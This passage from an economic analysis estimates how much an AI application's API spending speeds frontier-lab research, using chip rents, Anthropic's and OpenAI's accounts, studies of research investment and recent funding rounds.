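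The market for computing capacity weakened in November. The United States announced a rule on 16 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes thousands of B300 chips suddenly needing new customers. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report, relays a claim from The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. Some AI developers had also rented more servers than they needed and were trying to rent them out, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

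This may not have ended the shortage at the frontier labs. Elon Musk confirmed that his company SpaceX, which rents out GPUs, had cut its price for small clusters, but he said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). But a lab can serve customers from many small clusters more easily than it can train a large model on them, so cheap small clusters could ease the shortage for research somewhat.

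Demand may also be slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and raises the possibility that its products are nearing saturation. Growth of 45% in the third quarter is weak evidence of saturation, especially since Anthropic had been short of capacity.

### Outbidding other users of chips

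Frontier labs can get more compute without waiting for new chips if they can outbid the current users of existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses.

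Epoch AI's later estimates for the five labs add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. That is 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI assumes were running worldwide in its main scenario, which is consistent with "less than half". In the pessimistic scenario, where chips take longer to install and only 12 million were running, the labs' share was 51%, which is not.

The pass-through formula fits the labs' own chip purchases better than API sales. If a lab spends a fixed sum on chips, a 1% higher rent means about 1% fewer chips, so its demand elasticity is 1. The labs face a higher supply elasticity than the world's, ε_S, because a higher rent also makes other users give up some of their chips. If the labs' share of world compute is *k* and other users' demand elasticity is *b* in absolute value, the supply elasticity the labs face is (ε_S + (1 − *k*)*b*)/*k*.

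The table uses this formula to calculate what share of each extra dollar labs spend on compute would pay for more capacity. The rest would pay for higher rents. *b* is 1 if all other users can respond to the price, and 0.2 if long-term contracts keep four-fifths of their compute off the market.

| Labs' share of world compute | *b* | Short run (ε_S = 0.25) | Long run (ε_S = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
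| 40% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 100% | none | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With a 40% share, the labs could turn half to two-thirds of their extra spending into capacity even while the world's chip supply barely grew. Contracts matter a lot in the short run, and Epoch AI warns that much of the compute outside the labs is under long-term contract. Anthropic still expanded quickly in May 2026, when it leased more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX less than two months after one of Anthropic's founders visited Musk to broker a deal. Anthropic also asked Meta, which decided not to provide any capacity for the time being. The SpaceX lease didn't add to the frontier labs' total, because the capacity had belonged to Musk's own lab, xAI.

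Leading AI companies also have less and less room to gain compute by outbidding other buyers. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

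### How the effect changes over time

For the first few months, a lab's capacity is nearly fixed. If the lab rations its customers and leaves research alone, an extra application changes neither its revenue nor its research. If it takes the capacity from research, research slows slightly. The middle estimate of the example company's net frontier revenue is $1.5 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the example company's extra usage would take about $220,000 of compute a year away from research. Replacing that compute might cost closer to $370,000 at the B300 rents of October 2026, which were 70% higher than a year earlier.

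The extra revenue can more than make up for this if the lab eventually spends more than 15 cents of each extra dollar on research compute, or about 25 cents at the higher rents. But research may not benefit for a while. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A small change in this year's revenue is therefore unlikely to change how many chips it has next year, unless it can rent another cluster at short notice.

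If demand falls short of those commitments, the labs will have spare chips, and a new customer would bring in revenue without displacing anyone else's requests. The customer might still take a little computing capacity from research, because a lab would probably otherwise let its researchers use some of the spare chips.

If a capability is going to arrive within about a year, the revenue from an ordinary application therefore probably has almost no effect on when it arrives, and might even delay it slightly. If the capability is several years away, extra demand speeds research up, because the labs have time to turn the revenue into chips. The long-run column of the table suggests reducing the time shift by 10% to 25% to allow for higher rents. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in r, which alone changes the answer by a factor of six.

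## How API revenue becomes research compute

A lab that earns a dollar from API calls first has to pay for the chips that served them. If the customer bought through a cloud company such as Amazon, that company also keeps a cut. Only the rest can go to research. So the factor s, the research compute a lab buys out of each extra dollar of revenue, must be well below one, and the labs' accounts give a rough idea of how far below.

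### Where Anthropic's revenue goes

Epoch AI reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 accounts from figures that The Information reported near the end of that year. Revenue was $4.5 billion, and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 40%. That implies inference cost $2.7 billion. Anthropic spent another $4.1 billion on training models and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

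Training therefore cost 91 cents per dollar of revenue, but only 40 cents of each dollar remained after serving costs. Even if Anthropic had put its whole margin of $1.8 billion into training, investors would have had to supply the other $2.3 billion. An extra dollar of revenue could pay for at most 40 cents of research compute. Investors paid for anything beyond that, and the chain formula counts their money in v.

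Epoch AI's reconstruction of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending, $6.8 billion, was close. Anthropic has since published its accounts, as a company must before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion and revenue at $4.6 billion.

By 2026 the relation between margin and research had reversed. This is what Anthropic spent per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, calculated from the totals that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the filing:

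| Use | Cents per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | 15 |
| Cloud partners' fees and marketing | 19 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 36 |
| Staff and everything else | 34 |
| Total | 104 |

The total exceeds 100 because Anthropic made a small operating loss. After serving costs, 85 cents of each dollar remained, more than twice the cost of research compute, so customers' payments could have covered all of that compute. The 36 cents include Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. Much of that work is probably research too, since Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

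In the third quarter, Anthropic swung to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Compute of all kinds cost $9.9 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

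When demand exceeds the capacity it ordered in advance, Anthropic rents short-term capacity at a higher price per unit. Serving a customer on that capacity leaves a smaller margin, about 75 cents at October 2026 rental prices for B300s.

### The cloud partner's cut

Anthropic counts the full price of a sale through Amazon, Microsoft or Google as revenue and records the partner's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. When a builder pays Anthropic directly, no partner takes a cut, so more of each dollar is available for research. We can't work out the fee on any one sale from the 19 cents in the table, because that figure averages over direct sales and includes other marketing.

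A partner's cut may still fund frontier research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all resell Claude while competing with it. Some of Google's fee could pay for experiments at its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind, though there is no way to trace it.

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from leaks. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors describes an audited statement for 2025 that shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the statement, and the Financial Times verified it. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion of those costs on research and development. That is $1.15 per dollar of revenue, and the reported gross margin was only 33%.

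However, the 33% figure understates how much of an extra API dollar is left after inference costs. OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, but only about $4.5 billion of that served paying users. The rest served free ChatGPT users, and a new API customer doesn't add to their number. By this estimate, inference for paying users cost about 34 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving 66 cents. After Microsoft's share of about 20% of revenue, a rate that neither company has confirmed, about 46 cents remained.

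### Experiments and final training runs

A lab spends most of its research compute on work other than the final training runs for its released models, such as small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Their estimates are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

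These shares are rough. Denain and Wu had to estimate how much computation each model took, how efficiently the chips ran and what an hour on a chip cost. OpenAI's total of $5 billion comes from investor documents that included projections, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread part of the cost. But even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion. GPT-4.5's final run was probably OpenAI's most expensive that year. Epoch AI assumes it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The highest values in these ranges give $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

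Spending on experiments and spending on final training runs both bring capabilities forward. An experiment may reveal a better training method, so that the next model reaches a given level of capability with less computation. The final run uses the methods found so far to produce a model that people can use. A lab that skipped the experiments would risk hundreds of millions of dollars on an untested training method.

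If the 9.6% held at every lab, leaving experiments out of C would make the estimated time shift about ten times too large.

Experiments also help competitors. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns what worked at the frontier may be able to reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, an extra experiment at one lab speeds up several labs, which is a reason to pool their spending in C.

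### An extra dollar is not an average dollar

Because s concerns an additional dollar of revenue, none of the ratios above measures it. The closest estimate in the accounts comes from comparing two periods. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its spending on research compute rose by about $4.7 billion, or 31 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

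Anthropic ordered the capacity long before the new revenue arrived, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it became, so the new revenue can't have paid for those orders and the ratio doesn't show cause and effect. The ratio is also unstable. Total compute spending, including inference, rose by 32 cents per additional dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

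What a lab does with an extra dollar depends on what it is short of:

- A lab that is short of cash has research projects it would start if it could pay for them. It will spend nearly the whole margin, some on compute and some on people.
- A lab that is short of chips has to outbid other users for them, so part of the money goes to higher rents.
- If researchers are the scarce input, competition for them turns much of the money into higher pay.
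- If good ideas are scarce, more compute buys little, and the lab may save the money or cut its prices. Anthropic estimates that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The example company's $1.5 million of net frontier revenue wouldn't let Anthropic buy anything this year that it couldn't already afford, so s is close to zero in the short run.

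Over several years, s should be higher. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its long-term commitments in the twelve months after September, and Understanding AI estimates that the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute. A company in this position bases additional compute orders on forecast sales, and higher sales this year raise the forecast. The company will also eventually use the revenue for something, and a lab that believes its survival depends on having the best model will probably put a good part of it into research.

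This reasoning assumes that the lab notices the money. A lab that plans in billions won't revise an order because of one application's $1.5 million. But many small changes in revenue add up to one it does notice, so the expected effect of each small change can still be proportional to its size.

### Evidence on cash flow

Economists have measured how research spending at other companies responds to money coming in. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) covers American high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004, a period that includes a boom and a slump in research spending. The effect is hard to isolate because a company with good prospects tends to have both high cash flow and high research spending, even if neither causes the other.

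They dealt with this by modelling a company that can borrow freely. Such a company would spread its research over time according to costs and prospects, so once the model accounts for past research and sales, this year's cash flow shouldn't help predict its research. If it does, the company was probably short of money. To reduce the remaining problem of reverse causation, they predicted each year's finances from earlier years' data.

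Cash flow and money from new share issues both had significant effects on research at young companies (those on the stock market for 15 years or less), but little or no effect at mature companies. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom.

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic looked a lot like the young companies, because their research cost more than customers paid them and investors made up the difference. With over $130 billion on hand, Anthropic now looks more like a mature company, at least financially. But most research spending in the 1990s went on salaries, which companies avoid cutting because researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave. A lab can adjust its use of short-term chips faster than its payroll, but its long-term compute contracts may be even harder to cut. So the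 study supports a substantial s for a lab that needs cash and a small one for a lab that doesn't.

### Evidence on market size

Revenue can also affect research, even at companies with plenty of cash, by changing what they expect to earn from a better product. Most of the good evidence for this comes from medicine, where the size of a market can change for reasons unrelated to science.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs taken by middle-aged people grew relative to the market for those taken by young people. They calculated each drug category's potential market from the ages and incomes of its users, and compared changes in that market with the number of new drugs that regulators approved. A 1% increase in potential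 market size led to roughly 4% to 6% more new drugs.

That is a surprisingly strong response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data from many countries and got a preferred elasticity of only 0.23. Part of the effect in studies that compare drug categories may also come from companies moving researchers between diseases, which doesn't increase total research. Frontier labs can do less of this because most of their research goes into general models that serve every market.

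Multiplying these elasticities by the research compute a lab already buys per dollar of revenue converts them to research compute per extra dollar. Anthropic buys 36 cents of research compute per dollar of revenue, so an elasticity of 0.23 gives 8 cents and an elasticity of 4 gives $1.44. The second figure can exceed a dollar because drug companies can finance research from any source, so the results should be compared with s + v rather than s alone. Both studies count drugs rather than spending, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

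In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) estimated in dollars how much investment in vaccines responds to expected revenue. She examined three American policies that made existing vaccines more profitable: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare's 1993 decision to cover flu shots, and a 1986 law that protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. She compared clinical trials for the affected diseases with trials for other diseases, before and after each change. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new trials. She estimated that each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about six cents a year of additional investment.

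Six cents is probably low for a frontier lab. Labs spend about a third of their revenue on experiments, a far larger share than vaccine makers do, and they face rivals that could make their products obsolete within months. But Finkelstein found more trials without a corresponding increase in earlier-stage research, which suggests that companies mainly advanced vaccines they already knew how to make. Labs might likewise use extra revenue to improve and deploy existing methods rather than look for new ones. The policies she studied were also large, lasting and visible to the whole industry, unlike a single application's revenue.

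### Applications and the technology under them

*General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gives a theoretical reason to expect a response. A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, keeps improving, and makes further invention in those industries worthwhile. The paper's examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

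In their model, one company produces the general technology and chooses its quality, *z*. Companies in other industries buy it and choose how much to invest in their own applications, whose quality is *T*. A better general technology raises the return on improving an application. Better applications increase demand for the general technology, which raises its producer's return on improving it. Each side therefore invests more when the other does. In equilibrium, neither side wants to change its choice.

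This feedback amplifies an initial improvement. For example, suppose labs make their models 0.3% better whenever applications become 1% better, and builders make their applications 0.5% better whenever models become 1% better. If someone improves applications by 1%, the first round of responses adds another 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15%, and the next round adds 0.15 times that. Applications end up 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18%, better, and models about 0.35% better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

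AI labs and application builders both invest less than would be best for everyone, because neither captures all the benefits. A builder who gives a lab a reason to improve its model also helps every other builder, but can't charge them for it. The builder's effect on models therefore extends beyond the revenue from its own product, which is a reason to encourage applications for people who want faster progress, and a reason for concern for those who think general AI is arriving too fast.

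The model describes whole industries, however, not single companies. If another company would have built a similar literature-review assistant, the lab would have had nearly the same reason to improve its models. The more replaceable an application is, the less it adds to both the lab's incentive and its revenue. An application could have an effect out of proportion to its API bill if its example persuaded a lab that a large new market existed.

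The model also treats builders and the producer of the general technology as separate, but frontier labs often compete with their own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Builders have less reason to invest in a product they expect a lab to copy, which weakens the feedback.

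Over a period of years, s covers the research compute that a lab buys with an extra dollar, whether because it has more cash or because it expects a larger market. Adding this incentive effect to that s would count it twice.

### Ranges for s and C

A reasonable range for s over several years is 0.05 to 0.5, with 0.25 as a middle value. The upper end assumes that a builder pays Anthropic directly and that 85 cents of each dollar remain after the cost of serving the requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 66 cents of each revenue dollar left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and it spent 36 of those cents, or about 55%, on research compute. The same share of 85 cents is about 47 cents, which gives an s of roughly 0.5.

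The middle value, 25 cents, is the same share of the 46 cents that OpenAI had left from each API dollar in 2025. This value also fits Anthropic if nearly half of the money that could go to research compute goes to savings, price cuts or higher pay instead. The lower end is close to Finkelstein's six cents and to the eight cents implied by the smaller drug elasticity.

At the middle value of s, the example company's $1.5 million of net frontier revenue buys about $375,000 of research compute a year. Varying only s across its range gives $75,000 to $750,000. These figures are already net of the cost of serving the company's customers, so subtracting the capacity those customers use would count that cost twice.

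A reasonable range for C in 2026 is $60 billion to $150 billion, with $100 billion as a middle value. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* calculates that Anthropic's compute spending had reached close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic's part of C is about $26 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, OpenAI's part is about $25 billion.

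The other labs publish less, so their spending has to be estimated from the number of chips they have. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 28% of Epoch's later total of 6.1 million for the five largest labs. If OpenAI's $50 billion is also 28% of the five labs' compute spending, they spend about $180 billion, and half of that is $90 billion. This assumes that the labs' shares haven't changed and that they all pay the same price per chip. Google designs its own chips and probably pays less, while rents in 2026 may push the total up.

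The lower end of the range leaves out Meta and xAI, whose models have often trailed the best ones, and allows for a smaller research share at the remaining three. Smaller companies add little to the total. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $200 million or less on research compute in the year Denain and Wu examined.

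## How revenue growth attracts investor capital

A dollar of revenue can also attract money from investors, and v is the research compute that a lab buys with that money.

### Run rate, valuation and dilution

Investors usually judge a fast-growing lab by its run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A lab that takes in $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned far less over the previous twelve months. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier. Its recorded revenue for the first nine months of the year was only $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express.

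A lab's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and its valuation multiple is that price divided by its annual revenue. A lab usually raises money by selling new shares, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company (dilution). If a lab worth $900 billion sells $100 billion of new shares, the added cash makes it worth $1 trillion, and the new investors own 10% of it.

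A higher valuation brings a lab money only when it sells new shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That gain went to shareholders. If Anthropic had sold its 956 million new shares at the closing price, it would have received about $13.6 billion more.

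### Dickens's model of a subscription

In 2025, Michael Dickens built a simple model to estimate how much a paying chatbot subscriber would need to donate to AI safety charities to offset the harm of speeding up AI. In the first half of the model, he estimates the capital multiplier.

Dickens estimates how much one dollar of a lab's revenue adds to its valuation. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue, which could mean that investors expect a dollar of revenue today to become $36 of value later. They could also be paying for products that don't exist yet, in which case today's revenue hardly matters. Dickens uses 7 as his median, a typical multiple for a startup in 2025, and attributes the rest of Anthropic's multiple to high expectations of future products.

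He then estimates how much of the extra valuation turns into spending. Based on the history of AI companies and of startups in general, he expects a company to raise capital equal to 5% to 20% of its valuation, and he assumes that it spends what it raises. Multiplying the two steps gives the extra spending per dollar of revenue:

| Valuation added per dollar of revenue | Lab raises 5% of valuation | Lab raises 20% of valuation |
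| --- | --- | --- |
| $7 | $0.35 | $1.40 |
| $36 | $1.80 | $7.20 |

The model leaves out the subscription dollar itself, which the lab can also spend, so these figures represent only the capital multiplier. They cover all spending, only part of which goes to research compute. For an application, the figures apply only to dollars of net frontier revenue.

Dickens acknowledges that growth matters more to a valuation than revenue does, but argues that an extra dollar of revenue this year is also an extra dollar of growth. That is true only in the first year, because an application whose API bill stays at $10 million adds nothing to the lab's growth after that.

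### From extra spending to donations

The second half of the model divides the extra spending by $66 billion, Dickens's forecast of what frontier AI companies would spend in 2026. It then multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting all the harm those companies do. Dickens thinks people spend $30 million to $100 million a year on AI safety and 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which puts the cost between $300 million and $10 billion. The model's mean estimate is 87 cents of donations per dollar of subscription, and its median is 6 cents.

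The mean is much higher than the median because the model multiplies several very uncertain numbers. With a multiple of 7, a lab that raises 10% of its valuation and an offset cost of $5 billion, the estimate is about 5 cents. With a multiple of 36, a 20% raise and an offset cost of $10 billion, it is $1.09. Estimates can't fall below zero, so a minority of very high ones pulls up the mean without moving the median. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), only about one in eight is above the mean.

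The offset cost varies by a factor of 33, which accounts for much of this spread. It depends on how much good safety charities could do with more money. It doesn't affect acceleration, so someone who only wants to know the time shift can stop the calculation after estimating the extra spending.

The $66 billion forecast was much too low. Dickens added up about $63 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised, then assumed that these three accounted for half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. These assumptions actually give $84 billion a year. Anthropic alone had operating costs (revenue plus operating losses) of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The revenue and losses in CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion* imply that OpenAI spent another $37.7 billion in the second and third quarters. Together,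 the two companies spent about $72 billion by the end of September, excluding OpenAI's first quarter.

Dickens's forecast of industry spending was too low partly because he based it on money from investors, while Anthropic's customers paid for about 96% of its costs. The error makes his donation figures too high, since each extra dollar is a smaller share of a larger total. If the industry spends twice what he forecast, the donation figures fall by half.

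### Six large deals

The same two ratios can be calculated for recent deals:

| Deal | Raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Annual revenue ($ billion) | Multiple | Raised as share of valuation | Raised per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 12.7 | 24 | 13% | $3.15 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 15 | 350 | 9 | 39 | 4% | $1.67 |
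| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 24 | 36 | 14% | $5.08 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 47 | 21 | 7% | $1.38 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 15 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 | 1% | $0.30 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 105 | 1,500 | 81 | 19 | 7% | $1.30 |

Most of the revenue figures are run rates, but the first is OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about a third of that, so dividing by it instead would give over $9 in the last column. Anthropic's $15 billion is the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

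OpenAI also might not receive all of its $122 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. Without that $35 billion, OpenAI's figure in the last column falls to $3.63. The amount and valuation for Anthropic's May round come from Fortune (2026), and the run rate comes from Epoch AI.

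OpenAI's November round was much smaller than planned. The company sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but first closed on $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites a later CNBC figure of $15 billion. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI told investors that its revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, though another report said $70 billion. At a $70 billion run rate, the planned round would have raised 43 cents per dollar of revenue, and the $15 billion round raised 21 cents.

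The last row leaves out shares that existing shareholders sold, because that money didn't go to Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the whole deal at $107.3 billion, including $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. The $1.5 trillion valuation counts stock options and similar claims on the company. Without them, it is $1.1 trillion, and the multiple is 14 instead of 19.

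All six multiples are far above 7, but three of the six deals raised 7% of the valuation or less, near the bottom of Dickens's range, and a fourth raised only about 1%. The two errors partly cancel, and his range of $0.35 to $7.20 contains five of the six figures in the last column. This is weaker support than it seems, because the valuation cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied, leaving only money raised divided by revenue. That figure doesn't measure how much less labs would have raised with slightly less revenue.

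### Whether the revenue causes the investment

Comparing successive deals gives a somewhat better estimate of the effect of an extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic's valuation rose by about $16 for each additional dollar of run rate between November 2025 and May 2026, and again between May and November. OpenAI's rose by about $15 between March and November 2026, or $9 using the higher run-rate figure.

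But a better model can raise revenue and valuation at the same time, because it attracts customers and also convinces investors that the lab will stay ahead. An application that brings in the same revenue without improving the model gives investors less reason to believe this, so its effect on the valuation should be smaller than $16.

Valuations also moved a lot for reasons other than revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. AI shares were selling off at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the disclosure. thezvi reports that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by only about 4% after news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter, and thinks the drop was small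 because people already knew that its models had lost ground to competitors.

Similarly, OpenAI's run rate roughly doubled between March and November, but it raised about an eighth as much in the second round. This was partly because labs raise money in large lumps and partly because investors had become nervous about AI in general.

Investors also pay for expected revenue, so current revenue matters less. PitchBook (2026) calculates that a valuation of $965 billion requires Anthropic to have $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. At that valuation, each dollar of 2030 revenue is worth $2.10 to $2.80 today, so a dollar of API spending that stays flat until 2030 would add only that much. A dollar that grows as fast as the rest of Anthropic's revenue would add about $20.

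Revenue that investors already expect still affects a lab's valuation, because the valuation would fall if the revenue failed to appear. The expectation only means that the valuation may rise before the revenue arrives. Investors would hardly notice whether one application's revenue appeared, so its effect is an average over many small changes, as it was for a lab's chip orders.

### Labs that already have enough money

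Even if extra revenue raises a lab's valuation, the lab doesn't have to raise more money. Suppose a lab plans to raise $70 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, and its valuation then rises 1%. It can sell the same 7% stake and receive an extra $700 million. Or it can still raise $70 billion by selling about 6.9%, which benefits existing shareholders but gives research no extra money. Dickens's model assumes that the lab sells the same 7% stake.

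Anthropic had little need for the extra money because it already had a large cash reserve. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and used up only about 7% of it, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November. Some probably ordered more than they wanted, as investors often do when they expect to receive only part of an order, but Anthropic could almost certainly have sold more shares.

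Anthropic could also borrow heavily before it had much revenue. It announced a $50 billion data-centre programme in November 2025, when its run rate was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic leases, and about $15.2 billion for data centres.

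The lenders could accept so little revenue partly because Broadcom and Google, which both profit from the project, promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders still provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Those lenders must have been relying on Anthropic's future sales, the value of the chips, or both.

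Money a lab hasn't spent can still help its research. A supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a lab that has $130 billion in the bank, and a lab with that much cash can order more chips without worrying about one bad year. Epoch AI also argues that revenue growth makes lenders more confident. So capital Anthropic raises now may affect how much compute it has several years later, even if it never spends the money.

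OpenAI is a better example of a lab for which extra capital matters. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $15 billion would cover about four months of losses at that rate. Investors also gave it less money than it wanted on the terms it sought. If higher revenue had persuaded them to put in more, OpenAI would probably have spent much of the extra money.

The cloud companies that build data centres may be short of money too. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from these companies, describes capital as the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. If that is right, labs with plenty of cash could still get less compute because their suppliers can't finance it. Higher lab revenue might help suppliers too, by making their contracts look safer to lenders.

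Revenue at one lab can also affect how much investors put into others. PitchBook expects Anthropic's profit margin to become investors' benchmark for pricing OpenAI, so good results at Anthropic could raise OpenAI's valuation. But investors may also move money from one part of the AI industry to another. According to WGCU, Brad Gerstner said that his firm Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure, and he recommended Anthropic's shares as a way to invest in applications. If investors fund a lab with money taken out of the companies that build its data centres, less of that money adds to total investment in AI.

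### An application's own investors

Application companies raise money too, and can use it to sell AI below cost. Suppose the literature-review company pays its $10 million API bill but charges customers only $7 million a year. Its investors pay the other $3 million and the company's salaries. Growth of this kind can be expensive. The Information describes Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, as having both "booming growth" and "high cash burn".

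The investors' $3 million is already part of A, so adding it to v would count it twice. The subsidy can still change r, because customers who came for the low price might not have paid a rival's full price, in which case more of the API bill is additional. But if the same investors would otherwise have backed a rival with equally low prices, r hardly changes. The subsidy may also be temporary, since the company has to raise prices or cut costs when the money runs out.

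Whether the company takes capital away from labs depends on what its investors would have done instead. Venture capital firms often invest in both labs and application companies. Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz all took part in OpenAI's November round, according to Hindustan Times, and all three also back application companies. If one of them had put the $3 million into OpenAI's shares, OpenAI could have spent all of it. When OpenAI receives the same money as API revenue, it has only about $1.4 million left after inference costs and Microsoft's share, at 2025 rates. In that case, the application would leave OpenAI with less money for research.

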